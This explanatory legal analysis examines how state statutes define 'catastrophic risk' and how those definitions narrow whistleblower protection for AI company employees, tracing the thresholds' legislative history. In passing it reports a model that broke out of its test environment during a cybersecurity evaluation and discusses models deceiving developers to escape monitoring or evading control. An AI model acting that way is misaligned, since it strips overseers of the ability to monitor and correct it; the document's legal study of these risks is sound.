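# How legal definitions of catastrophic AI risk limit what employees can safely report

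## Why does the definition of a catastrophe matter to an employee who wants to report a danger?

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish employees for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. In 2025 and 2026, the US states of California, New York and Illinois passed laws on the companies that train the most powerful AI models, and the California and Illinois laws include whistleblower clauses. Those clauses protect an employee who warns of a danger only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which is roughly a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. An employee who wants to report a smaller danger, or one whose size nobody can yet estimate, has to rely on another law for protection, and there may not be one.

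Only one of the three state laws is in force in early December 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect the same day, including its whistleblower clause, but its requirements to publish a safety framework and undergo audits don't begin until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Unlike the state laws, the European Union's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, sets no casualty figure for its central term, "systemic risk", and EU law makes an employee's protection depend on reporting a breach of law.

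### What an employee risks by speaking

Most private-sector jobs in the United States are "at will", meaning the employer may end them at any time, for almost any reason or none, unless a contract or law forbids that reason. Someone who is fired after reporting a worry about an AI model to a regulator therefore has a claim only if an exception to the at-will rule applies, even if the worry was correct. Judges have made one such exception for dismissals that violate public policy. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labour-law blog OnLabor, thinks it might help a person fired for disclosing a serious AI risk. But an employee can bring that claim only after being fired, and Gantt argues that people will speak up only if the law assures them beforehand that they will keep their jobs.

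When employers dismiss someone for reporting a danger, they rarely give the report as the reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues considering a report of their own can tell who is right.

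An employee who reports a danger at an AI company may risk losing unusually high pay. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put the median engineer's pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity (company stock or something like it). It adds that many employees in the industry are not US citizens and depend on their employer for a visa, so losing the job can mean losing the right to stay in the country. Ganz and Koch campaign for stronger protection, but neither point is controversial. Contracts also restrict what employees can say. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to share the company's information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticize the company, even if the criticism reveals no secret.

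Daniel Kokotajlo was asked to sign the second kind of contract when he left OpenAI. He had joined in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. According to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, he told chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety", saw little change, and quit in April 2024. The exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause. Kelsey Piper of Vox, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, had seen the agreement and wrote that it bound people for life, that even admitting it existed was a breach, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million, which he said was the vast majority of what he owned.

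Vox published the terms in May 2024. OpenAI responded that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and it promised to drop the clause and release former employees from it. Altman said he had not known about the provision, but Gizmodo soon reported on leaked documents, signed by Altman and other senior executives, that made equity conditional in this way. Press coverage settled the matter after the law had offered what Sayidali and colleagues call "scant protection".

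### Reporting a violation and reporting a danger

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism over risks; to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body; to let staff raise concerns openly as long as they protect trade secrets; and not to retaliate against people who make confidential information public after other channels have failed.

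The signatories called ordinary whistleblower protections "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", when many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who represented the group for free, made the same point to the New York Times. A California State Assembly committee later quoted the letter in its analysis of SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill.

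The complaint depends on a distinction between two kinds of protection. Violation-based protection covers an employee who reports a suspected breach of law. Danger-based protection covers an employee who reports a danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The difference may matter little in a heavily regulated industry, because an engineer who finds an unsafe aircraft part will usually find a rule that the part breaches. AI has far fewer such rules. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An employee who had foreseen this and told a government body in advance would have been reporting a danger, but quite possibly not a violation of any law.

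An older allegation by Kokotajlo shows how a new law can make skipping a safety review a violation. He told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, using what some OpenAI staff believed was the unreleased GPT-4, without approval from a safety board that the two companies ran together. Microsoft denied that the tests used any OpenAI model. Even if the story were true, no AI statute at the time required the companies to respect the board, which they had set up themselves. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer, which is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If its framework promises a review before release, skipping the review is now a violation, and any employee in California may report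 it with protection. If the company handles a danger exactly as its framework provides, however, the danger is not a violation.

Protection for reporting dangers of that sort depends largely on the state. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects only reports of violations. New York's general statute, as published on the State Senate's website, protects an employee who reasonably believes that the employer's conduct either breaks a law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state to go beyond violations, but the Illinois Whistleblower Act also covers a substantial and specific danger. Neither the New York nor the Illinois statute contains a casualty figure. No general federal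 whistleblower law covers private employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers dangers but applies only to government employees, and bills to protect AI employees are still before Congress.

The definition of a catastrophe matters most in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. SB 53 is the main statute there protecting AI employees who warn of a danger that breaks no law, and it protects those warnings only if the danger meets its definition of a "catastrophic risk". Gantt gives the example of a model that makes users emotionally dependent and contributes to psychotic episodes. An employee who warned of this early would have described a real danger to health, but probably not a "catastrophic risk".

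A few words in a statute can determine which reports the law protects. Before New York's legislature amended the state's general whistleblower statute, employees had to report a violation that also created a danger. Judges "routinely dismissed" claims where the violation created no specific danger to public health, according to a decision on the New York State Unified Court System's website, which left people who reported tax evasion or sexual harassment unprotected. The statute now requires only a violation or a danger.

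### The four parts of whistleblower protection

Every whistleblower law has to define who is protected, what they can report, to whom, and how sure they must be that it is true. A report must meet all four conditions to be a protected disclosure, meaning one that an employer may not punish an employee for making.

General statutes tend to cover all employees, but SB 53 limits its danger-based protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The statute defines four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. It is not yet clear which employees are covered. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often hire them for red-teaming, which means deliberately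 trying to make a model misbehave.

A law can protect employees who report violations, dangers or both. If it covers dangers, the legislature must also decide what kind and how large they must be. The 2024 letter could leave "risk-related concerns" undefined, but that is harder to do in a statute that exposes companies to lawsuits.

Protection also depends on who receives the report. Under SB 53, a covered employee may go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists are not on the list, so the clause does not include the letter's fourth request, protection for going public as a last resort. Even Ganz and Koch advise US legislators against adding this protection, because they consider it unprecedented in the country.

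The two main standards of belief are good faith and reasonable belief, and California's SB 53 uses both. An employee acts in good faith if they honestly believe what they report. A reasonable belief must also be one that a person with the same knowledge and position could sensibly hold, even if it proves wrong. California's phrase is "reasonable cause to believe", and courts have said a good deal about how much error such wording allows. Good faith is enough to use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under that clause if the company learns their name and punishes them.

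The definition of a catastrophe affects three of these four parts. It limits what a danger report may be about. It helps determine who is covered, because two of the four kinds of critical safety incident refer back to catastrophic risk. It also sets what the employee must have reasonable cause to believe, which is much more than "this is unsafe". The definition also affects whether a confidentiality agreement can be enforced. SB 53 forbids a company to enforce an agreement that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, but a confidentiality agreement still applies to a report that falls outside the definition, unless another law overrides it. An employee who misjudges the size of a risk could therefore lose their job and also be in breach of contract.

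### The company's duty and the employee's right

SB 53 also requires companies to report certain events to the state. This duty is separate from the employee's right to report concerns, which is in a different code of California law and works differently.

| | Company's duty to report incidents | Employee's right to report concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Every frontier developer | Covered employees |
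| What | A critical safety incident | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers |
| To whom | The Office of Emergency Services | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to act |
| When | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Whenever the employee chooses, if at all |
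| If the company breaks the rule | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer | The employee can sue |

The biggest practical difference between a company's duty to report and an employee's right to report is timing. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident that a company must report require that harm has already happened: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury after loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Otherwise, the Institute for Law &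 AI notes, a company that sees a serious danger coming has no duty to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The employee's right to report covers this earlier period, but no employee has to use it.

Incident reports and whistleblower reports also have different recipients, so a well-meaning employee could send a warning to the wrong office. The Office of Emergency Services accepts incident reports from the public as well as from companies, but SB 53's whistleblower clause does not list it as a recipient. The clause may therefore not protect a covered employee who warns the office about a danger but has no violation to report. Illinois avoids the problem by naming its emergency management agency as a recipient.

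A company that fails to report a critical safety incident breaks the law, so any employee, covered or not, who has reasonable cause to believe this has happened can report the failure under California's general statute. But this route is open only if the event counts as a critical safety incident. If a model deceives its developers and the company concludes that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, then on that reading the company has nothing to report and its employees have no failure to disclose. The danger-based route may be closed to them for much the same reason.

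New York adopted reporting duties for AI developers but no new protections for their employees. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as Illinois does, and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. Earlier drafts protected whistleblowers, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists those protections among the provisions left out of the final version. AI engineers in New York will therefore have to rely on the general whistleblower statute, which may protect them better because it requires a substantial and specific danger but sets no minimum number of victims.

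## What exactly counts as a catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois?

California, New York and Illinois define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to the other two. California has the definition in both the Business and Professions Code, which sets out what AI companies must do, and the Labor Code, which protects their employees. New York and Illinois each have it once. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois version on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

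For an employee in California, the version that matters is the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*. It contains five tests, and a risk that fails any one of them is not a catastrophic risk:

1. The risk must be "foreseeable and material".
2. The company's work with the model, whether it is developing, storing, using or deploying it, must be what threatens to "materially contribute" to the harm.
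3. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
4. The harm must arise from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things: give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

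Three exclusions then remove certain risks that would otherwise qualify, and under a separate rule, a fall in share value does not count as damage.

Only the third test contains figures. None of the three states' acts defines "foreseeable", "material", "serious injury", "single incident", "expert-level", "meaningful", "cyberattack" or "evading", although all of them define "affiliate" and "model weight". Agencies have little power to fill the gaps. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". New York is a partial exception because its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement the law. That office could define "single incident",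 although its definition would not bind a court in California.

### How likely the harm is and how much the company contributes

The statutes set no minimum probability for a "foreseeable and material" risk. A court might borrow the test from negligence law, under which harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it. "Material" normally means significant enough to matter, which could include a small chance of enormous harm. But an engineer who estimates the chance of disaster at one in 100, or even one in 10,000, cannot look up whether that is high enough.

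The second test is probably easier to meet, because the developer does not have to be the only or main cause of the harm. The definition covers storage and internal use as well as release, so a danger from a model that has never left the company's servers can count. It is unclear how large a contribution must be to count as "material." If a model helps a group of trained chemists with one step out of twenty, the company will argue that the chemists did the work. New York's act expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that another person or factor was responsible.

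### More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion

A risk of killing exactly 50 people does not qualify, because the threshold is "more than 50". The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) mistakenly describes a bill with the same threshold as covering the death of "50 or more people", when the text says "more than fifty". The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and calls the threshold unprecedented.

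Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and property damage count separately, so a risk of 40 deaths and $900 million of damage meets neither threshold, although most people would call it a catastrophe.

"Serious injury" may include more than physical injury. The rule on urgent incident reports in the same acts refers to "serious physical injury", so an employee could argue that the legislatures deliberately left "physical" out of the definition of catastrophic risk. Even then, Gantt's example of a chatbot that contributes to psychotic episodes would not qualify, because the harm happens to one user at a time and the model does none of the things listed in the definition.

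California's Business and Professions Code and the New York and Illinois acts define property as "tangible or intangible," which should cover at least some digital assets. California's Labor Code does not repeat that definition. A court would probably read the two codes alike, since the legislature passed both provisions in one bill and added a clause requiring a liberal construction, but an employer's lawyer could argue that the Labor Code's definition is narrower.

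All three states exclude losses in the value of equity, presumably because share prices can fall by billions on bad news alone. If a model acting alone destroys $300 million of equipment and records, and the victim's shares then fall by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts.

In California and Illinois, employees who report a catastrophic risk that threatens only property might not be protected. Both states' whistleblower clauses cover warnings of a danger to "public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The risk that a model could wipe out $2 billion in bank records might therefore meet the definition, but an employee who reported it might not be protected unless people would also be in danger.

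### A single incident

The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that could cause hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. Those deaths might not arise from one incident, in which case they wouldn't meet the definition, however many there were. Similarly, a model that defrauded 200,000 people of $10,000 each would cause $2 billion in losses, but each fraud might be a separate incident.

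The words limit the number of incidents, not how long the harm takes. If someone releases a pathogen once and it kills thousands of people over a year, all the deaths arise from that release. Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose self-spreading malware shuts down 60 hospitals over two weeks and one patient dies in each. An employee would describe this as one attack, while the employer would describe it as 60 separate attacks.

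The single-incident limit probably applies to deaths as well as property damage. In the California, New York and Illinois texts, the phrase about a single incident follows the words about property without a comma, so an employee's lawyer could argue that it restricts only property damage and that deaths may be spread over many incidents. But the list of model behaviours depends on the same phrase. If the phrase did not apply to deaths, neither would the list, and any risk of 51 deaths to which a model materially contributed would be catastrophic, whatever the model did. It is hard to believe that three legislatures meant that. The Institute for Law & AI also applies the limit to deaths.

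### What the model has to do

Help with weapons is the only item on the list that clearly covers a person who uses the model as a tool to do harm. It covers only four types of weapon, so advice on conventional explosives does not count, however many people the bomb might kill. The help must also be "expert-level", which is an imperfect measure of the danger because a model that teaches a beginner the basics might add more risk than one that gives an expert advanced advice.

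The wording on crime works the other way, because it applies only when the model acts without a human. If a gang uses a model to attack hospital networks and a gang member approves each step, the risk falls outside the definition even if 200 patients would die. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the definition excludes any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs the model to commit, "no matter how large the scale".

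That may go slightly too far. Suppose someone gives an AI agent a target and a single instruction, then leaves it to work for three days. A human has directed the attack, but nobody has overseen it. The statutory words "oversight, intervention, or supervision" describe what people do while the model is acting, more than who gave the order. On that reading, the attack counts. Since agents now often work for long periods without anyone watching, the courts' choice of reading may matter a lot.

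The short list of crimes includes theft by false pretense, which covers much of what people call fraud, but leaves out manslaughter, arson and sabotage. The statutes also leave the question of intent unclear. Murder generally depends on the killer's state of mind, but the statutes compare the model's conduct with the same conduct by a human without specifying that human's state of mind.

Accidents are perhaps the largest gap in these definitions. Suppose a company lets a model run a chemical plant unsupervised, and the model misreads a sensor and releases gas that kills 80 people. Nobody has made a weapon or carried out a cyberattack, and there has probably been no murder. The model has not evaded anyone's control either, because it was doing the job it had been given. A covered employee who warned of such an accident would be reporting a danger to public safety that does not meet the definition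 of a catastrophic risk.

Evading control is the broadest of the three behaviours because it involves no weapon or crime. It could describe a model that copies itself to an outside server, and perhaps one that switches off its monitoring software. It does not naturally describe a stolen model, because the developer has lost control of the copy but the model has not evaded anything. A danger from the theft would have to fall under one of the other two behaviours.

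### The three exclusions

The first exclusion covers information that a model outputs if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, such as a recipe in a library book. A rival company's chatbot does not count as a public source, so a developer cannot excuse its own model's output by showing that a competitor's model gives the same information. The exclusion applies only to information, and expert help often involves more than that. For example, a model that works out why an experiment failed has arguably given help that isn't available in any book.

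The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, but not by state or foreign governments. An engineer worried about a military use of a model would have to judge whether that use is lawful, which may depend on classified facts.

The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model does not materially contribute to that harm. It seems to add little because the second test already requires a material contribution, though by the developer's activity rather than by the model.

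### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same four kinds of reportable incident as California and New York: stolen or altered weights, loss of control, a catastrophic risk that materializes, and deception that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". All but deception require actual harm, though for weights and loss of control a single injury, such as a broken arm, is enough to require a company to report. But an employee who warns of a danger before anyone is hurt is protected only if the risk is to more than 50 people or of a very large loss of property.

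It is less clear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has materialized. If a model helps someone release a nerve agent that could have killed thousands, but the wind limits the deaths to 12, a catastrophic risk has arguably materialized and caused harm. The wording doesn't require actual harm to more than 50 people, but a company could argue that the risk described in the statute never materialized.

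All five tests also apply to deception, because that provision refers to catastrophic risk. A model that lies to its developers to finish a routine task sooner has used deception, but engineers could easily disagree about whether it has demonstrated an increased risk of a weapons attack, an autonomous crime or an escape on the scale the statute sets.

### Differences between the texts

The table compares the texts, including a definition that Connecticut enacted in 2026.

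| | California Labor Code | California Business and Professions Code | New York and Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the definition governs | Whistleblower protection | Developers' duties | Developers' duties; in Illinois, also whistleblower protection | Whistleblower protection |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 |
| Type of model | Foundation model | Frontier model | Frontier model | "Frontier model", with no definition |
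| Size of harm | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | Same | Same | Same |
| Model behaviour | Weapons help; unsupervised cyberattack or crime; evading control | Same | Same | Weapons help; unsupervised cyberattack or crime |
| Harm required when someone steals or alters weights | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Death or bodily injury | Death or bodily injury | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property |
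| Meaning of "property" | Not defined | Tangible or intangible | Tangible or intangible | Tangible or intangible |

California's two definitions of catastrophic risk differ from each other more than the one in the Business and Professions Code differs from those in New York and Illinois law. The same bill, SB 53, created both California definitions, and it contains no explanation for the differences.

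The Labor Code defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model above the 10^26 computing threshold. A covered employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller general-purpose models. The company's duties to publish a framework and report incidents apply only to its frontier models, so it may have no obligation to assess the danger the employee reports. The wording looks deliberate, because the heading of the Labor Code chapter also refers to "AI Foundation Models".

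An employee in Illinois will not have this option under the new act, which uses "frontier model" in its whistleblower provisions too. Even in California, the smaller model must be a general-purpose one. A specialized program that only designs proteins is probably not a foundation model, even if it could help someone design a toxin.

The other difference concerns stolen or altered weights. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and use the model to empty bank accounts, but nobody is hurt. This is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, because people have lost property, but not under the Business and Professions Code. The company therefore has no duty to tell the Office of Emergency Services, unless the theft is also large enough and of the right kind to be a catastrophic risk that has materialized. An employee who had read only the Labor Code might wrongly conclude that the company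 was breaking the law by keeping quiet.

The Labor Code uses "critical safety incident" only to define covered employees, whose work must concern the risk of such incidents. Its broader wording, which counts property loss, therefore covers more employees without making the theft itself reportable. This supports the Institute for Law & AI's suggestion that anyone with some responsibility for information security might be covered, since their job includes protecting weights from theft, which often causes financial loss. A security engineer in Illinois will have a weaker argument, because a theft counts there only if it results in death or bodily injury.

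### Connecticut's definition

Lists of state laws on frontier AI tend to leave out Connecticut. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published on 22 October by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, names only California, New York and Illinois. Connecticut was probably left out because it did not pass a general law on frontier models. Its definition of catastrophic risk is in one section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a 74-page act that also deals with AI companions and subscriptions. That section has rules on whistleblowers but no duty to publish a safety framework or report incidents to the state. The Connecticut Governor's Office announced the signing on 2 June in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). The section took effect on 1 October, making Connecticut the second state, after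 California, with such a definition in force.

Connecticut kept the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but removed evading control from the list of model behaviours (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The state's definition of a covered employee still includes people who manage the risk of losing control of a model, but they cannot rely on the catastrophic-risk clause to warn about a loss of control unless the model might also help with a weapon or commit an unsupervised cyberattack or crime.

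Of the four states, only Connecticut defines "cyberattack". The attacker must gain access without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, and must also impair the integrity or availability of data or a system. If a model copied a hospital's patient records but left everything working, that would not be a cyberattack under this definition, though it might be theft.

Connecticut is less precise than the other states about the type of model covered. An earlier version of the bill from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) defined catastrophic risk by reference to a "foundation model". The final act says "frontier model" but never defines it. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* notes that the computing threshold appears in the definition of "frontier developer" instead. A court would probably apply the threshold to the model as well, but an employee worried about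 a smaller model could point to the missing definition and argue that any foundation model from a frontier developer counts.

A one-word difference narrows Connecticut's definition. Its exclusion for public information applies when the information is available from any source other than "the foundation model", while the other states' definitions use "a foundation model". Read literally, Connecticut's wording lets a developer point to a competitor's chatbot as a public source. If several companies' models all give the same dangerous answer, each company could say that the information was already available from the others.

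Other states have considered similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The Massachusetts bill was still a proposal on 20 August 2026, when Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that its supporters wanted the strictest state safeguards in the country. The states AEI named two months later did not include Michigan or Massachusetts.

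## Where did the figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from?

Legislators recorded no reason for either figure. Erik Mebust, spokesman for State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the California law, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had to be made to understand the consequences of large-scale accidents. "We had to pick a number," he said. Wiener's first bill had no casualty figure. Later bills in California, New York and Illinois set it at 100. California lowered it to 50 in July 2025, and the other two states adopted California's definition.

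| Bill or version | Term | Size of harm | Limit on incidents | Who could report a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Critical harm | "Mass casualties" or at least $500 million | None | Employees, contractors, advisers |
| California SB 53, March 2025 | Critical risk | More than 100 people or more than $1 billion | None | Employees |
| California SB 53, July 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 people, then more than 50; more than $1 billion | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Employees and contractors |
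| California SB 53, September 2025 (final) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | Single incident | Covered employees |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 | Critical harm | At least 100 people or at least $1 billion | None | No clause |
| New York RAISE Act, March 2026 (final) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | Single incident | No clause |
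| Illinois HB 3506 (not enacted) | Critical risk | More than 100 people or more than $1 billion | None | Employees, officers, some contractors and unpaid advisers |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 (final) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | Single incident | Covered employees |

### SB 1047 and "critical harm"

SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass".

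The bill's whistleblower clause also used the term "critical harm". Broad-Cavanagh's *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections* explains that employees could have gone to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they reasonably believed that the company was breaking the bill's rules or that a model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The same protection would have covered contractors and subcontractors. So in 2024 one definition already applied to both the bill's safety rules and its whistleblower protections, but it was looser than the later definitions. An employee worried about an unusual kind of disaster could have relied on its catch-all, which none of the later definitions contains.

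Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. By then, 165 companies and organizations had opposed it, and more than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies had written to support it. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He did not object to the definition of critical harm or the whistleblower clause.

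Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. Their June 2025 report suggested that legislators consider protecting reports of more than just lawbreaking.

### A figure of 100, for whistleblowers only

By then Wiener had introduced SB 53, which at first did little more than plan a public computing cluster and protect whistleblowers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the March version, reports that the bill defined "critical risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work would result in the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of the four listed types, a cyberattack, a crime by a model acting with limited human intervention, or a model evading control. The crime could be any that required intent, recklessness or gross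 negligence. The harm did not have to arise from a single incident, and any employee could report such a risk.

The March bill did not require companies to plan for critical risks, so California's first use of the figure of 100 was to decide which employees' warnings the law would protect.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Like the signatories of the 2024 open letter, they argued that protecting only reports of lawbreaking was not enough for AI, and they wanted to "carefully expand" existing protection to cover serious catastrophic risks. Their argument explains why the clause covered dangers, and perhaps why it covered only very large ones, but not why the threshold was 100 people. The committee received no opposition by the deadline, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA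 SB53* (2025).

The same two figures appeared in bills in New York and Illinois. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (HB 3506) also contains the March bill's unusual phrase "damage to rights in money or property", which suggests that the drafters had a common source. Unlike the March bill, HB 3506 required companies to publish safety plans, so from the start its figures determined both which risks the plans had to cover and which risks employees were protected in reporting. Neither bill contains a reason for choosing 100 people, or for a damage figure twice as high as SB 1047's.

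### From 100 to 50

In July 2025 Wiener greatly expanded SB 53. He kept the whistleblower clause and added duties for companies, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. "Critical risk" became "catastrophic risk", and the term now also determined what large developers had to assess and plan for.

The fullest official account of the threshold is in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. While discussing which risks companies' duties should address, the committee wrote that the high figure "creates a regime in which only the most dire situations are captured". It left the merits of the whistleblower clause to the Assembly Judiciary Committee and did not consider how the threshold would affect employees' reports. But company duties and whistleblower protections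 call for different thresholds. A high threshold spares companies the expense of writing plans for many more risks, but it also leaves employees unprotected when they warn of anything below it.

The July definition was broader than the final one. The harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so a model that defrauded 200,000 people in one scheme might have qualified. The model had to have a "dangerous capability", a separately defined term that included assisting in a cyberattack as well as conducting one. A gang's use of a model to attack hospitals would therefore have counted even if a gang member approved every step. The list of crimes included any serious or violent felony.

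The committee's amendments lowered the figure from 100 people to 50. The San Francisco Public Press dates this change to 5 September, but it already appears in the marked-up text of the July analysis. The committee approved the bill "as amended" on 16 July (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Assembly Committee Rollcalls*, 2025), and the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) refers to a version amended the next day.

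The privacy committee explained each of its other main amendments, including a revenue threshold for large developers and a requirement for outside audits, but not why it cut the casualty figure from 100 to 50. The closest thing to a reason is a remark its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, made to Wiener at a hearing when the figure was still 100. After saying that they were both Jewish and believed every life was sacred, she told him, "I don't know where you'd get a hundred? That seems like a lot," and suggested continuing the conversation. Her objection probably led to the change, but it would have applied equally to 50. The $1 billion figure stayed the same throughout.

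### The September amendments

Wiener made most of the other changes after the July vote, in negotiations with the governor's office, companies and advocacy groups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection produced a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September. It lists the ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

The 5 September version merged "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk". The new definition no longer covered schemes, courses of conduct or help with a cyberattack. It reduced the list of crimes to murder, assault, extortion and theft, and covered them only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight, rather than with "limited human intervention" as before. Legislators also added the exclusions for publicly available information, lawful federal activity and falls in share value.

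They also narrowed the list of critical safety incidents. In July, reportable incidents included any theft of a model's weights and any deception by a model, outside a test, to escape its developer's monitoring. By September, a theft counted only if someone died or was injured, and deception counted only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that a theft matters before anyone is hurt because a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards.

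The July amendments included one kind of incident that later disappeared. A company would have had to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached a dangerous-capability or catastrophic-risk threshold in the company's own safety protocol. If the company failed to do so, an employee could have reported a clear violation without estimating how many people might die.

The whistleblower clause became narrower in the same few days. The California Legislature's analysis of the 2 September version still describes protection for employees and contractors. Three days later, the clause covered only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Similar wording in the earlier HB 3506 limited which contractors and unpaid advisers were protected, but that bill protected all employees. The September analysis lists the removal of contractors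 as a change, but not the new limit on which employees were covered.

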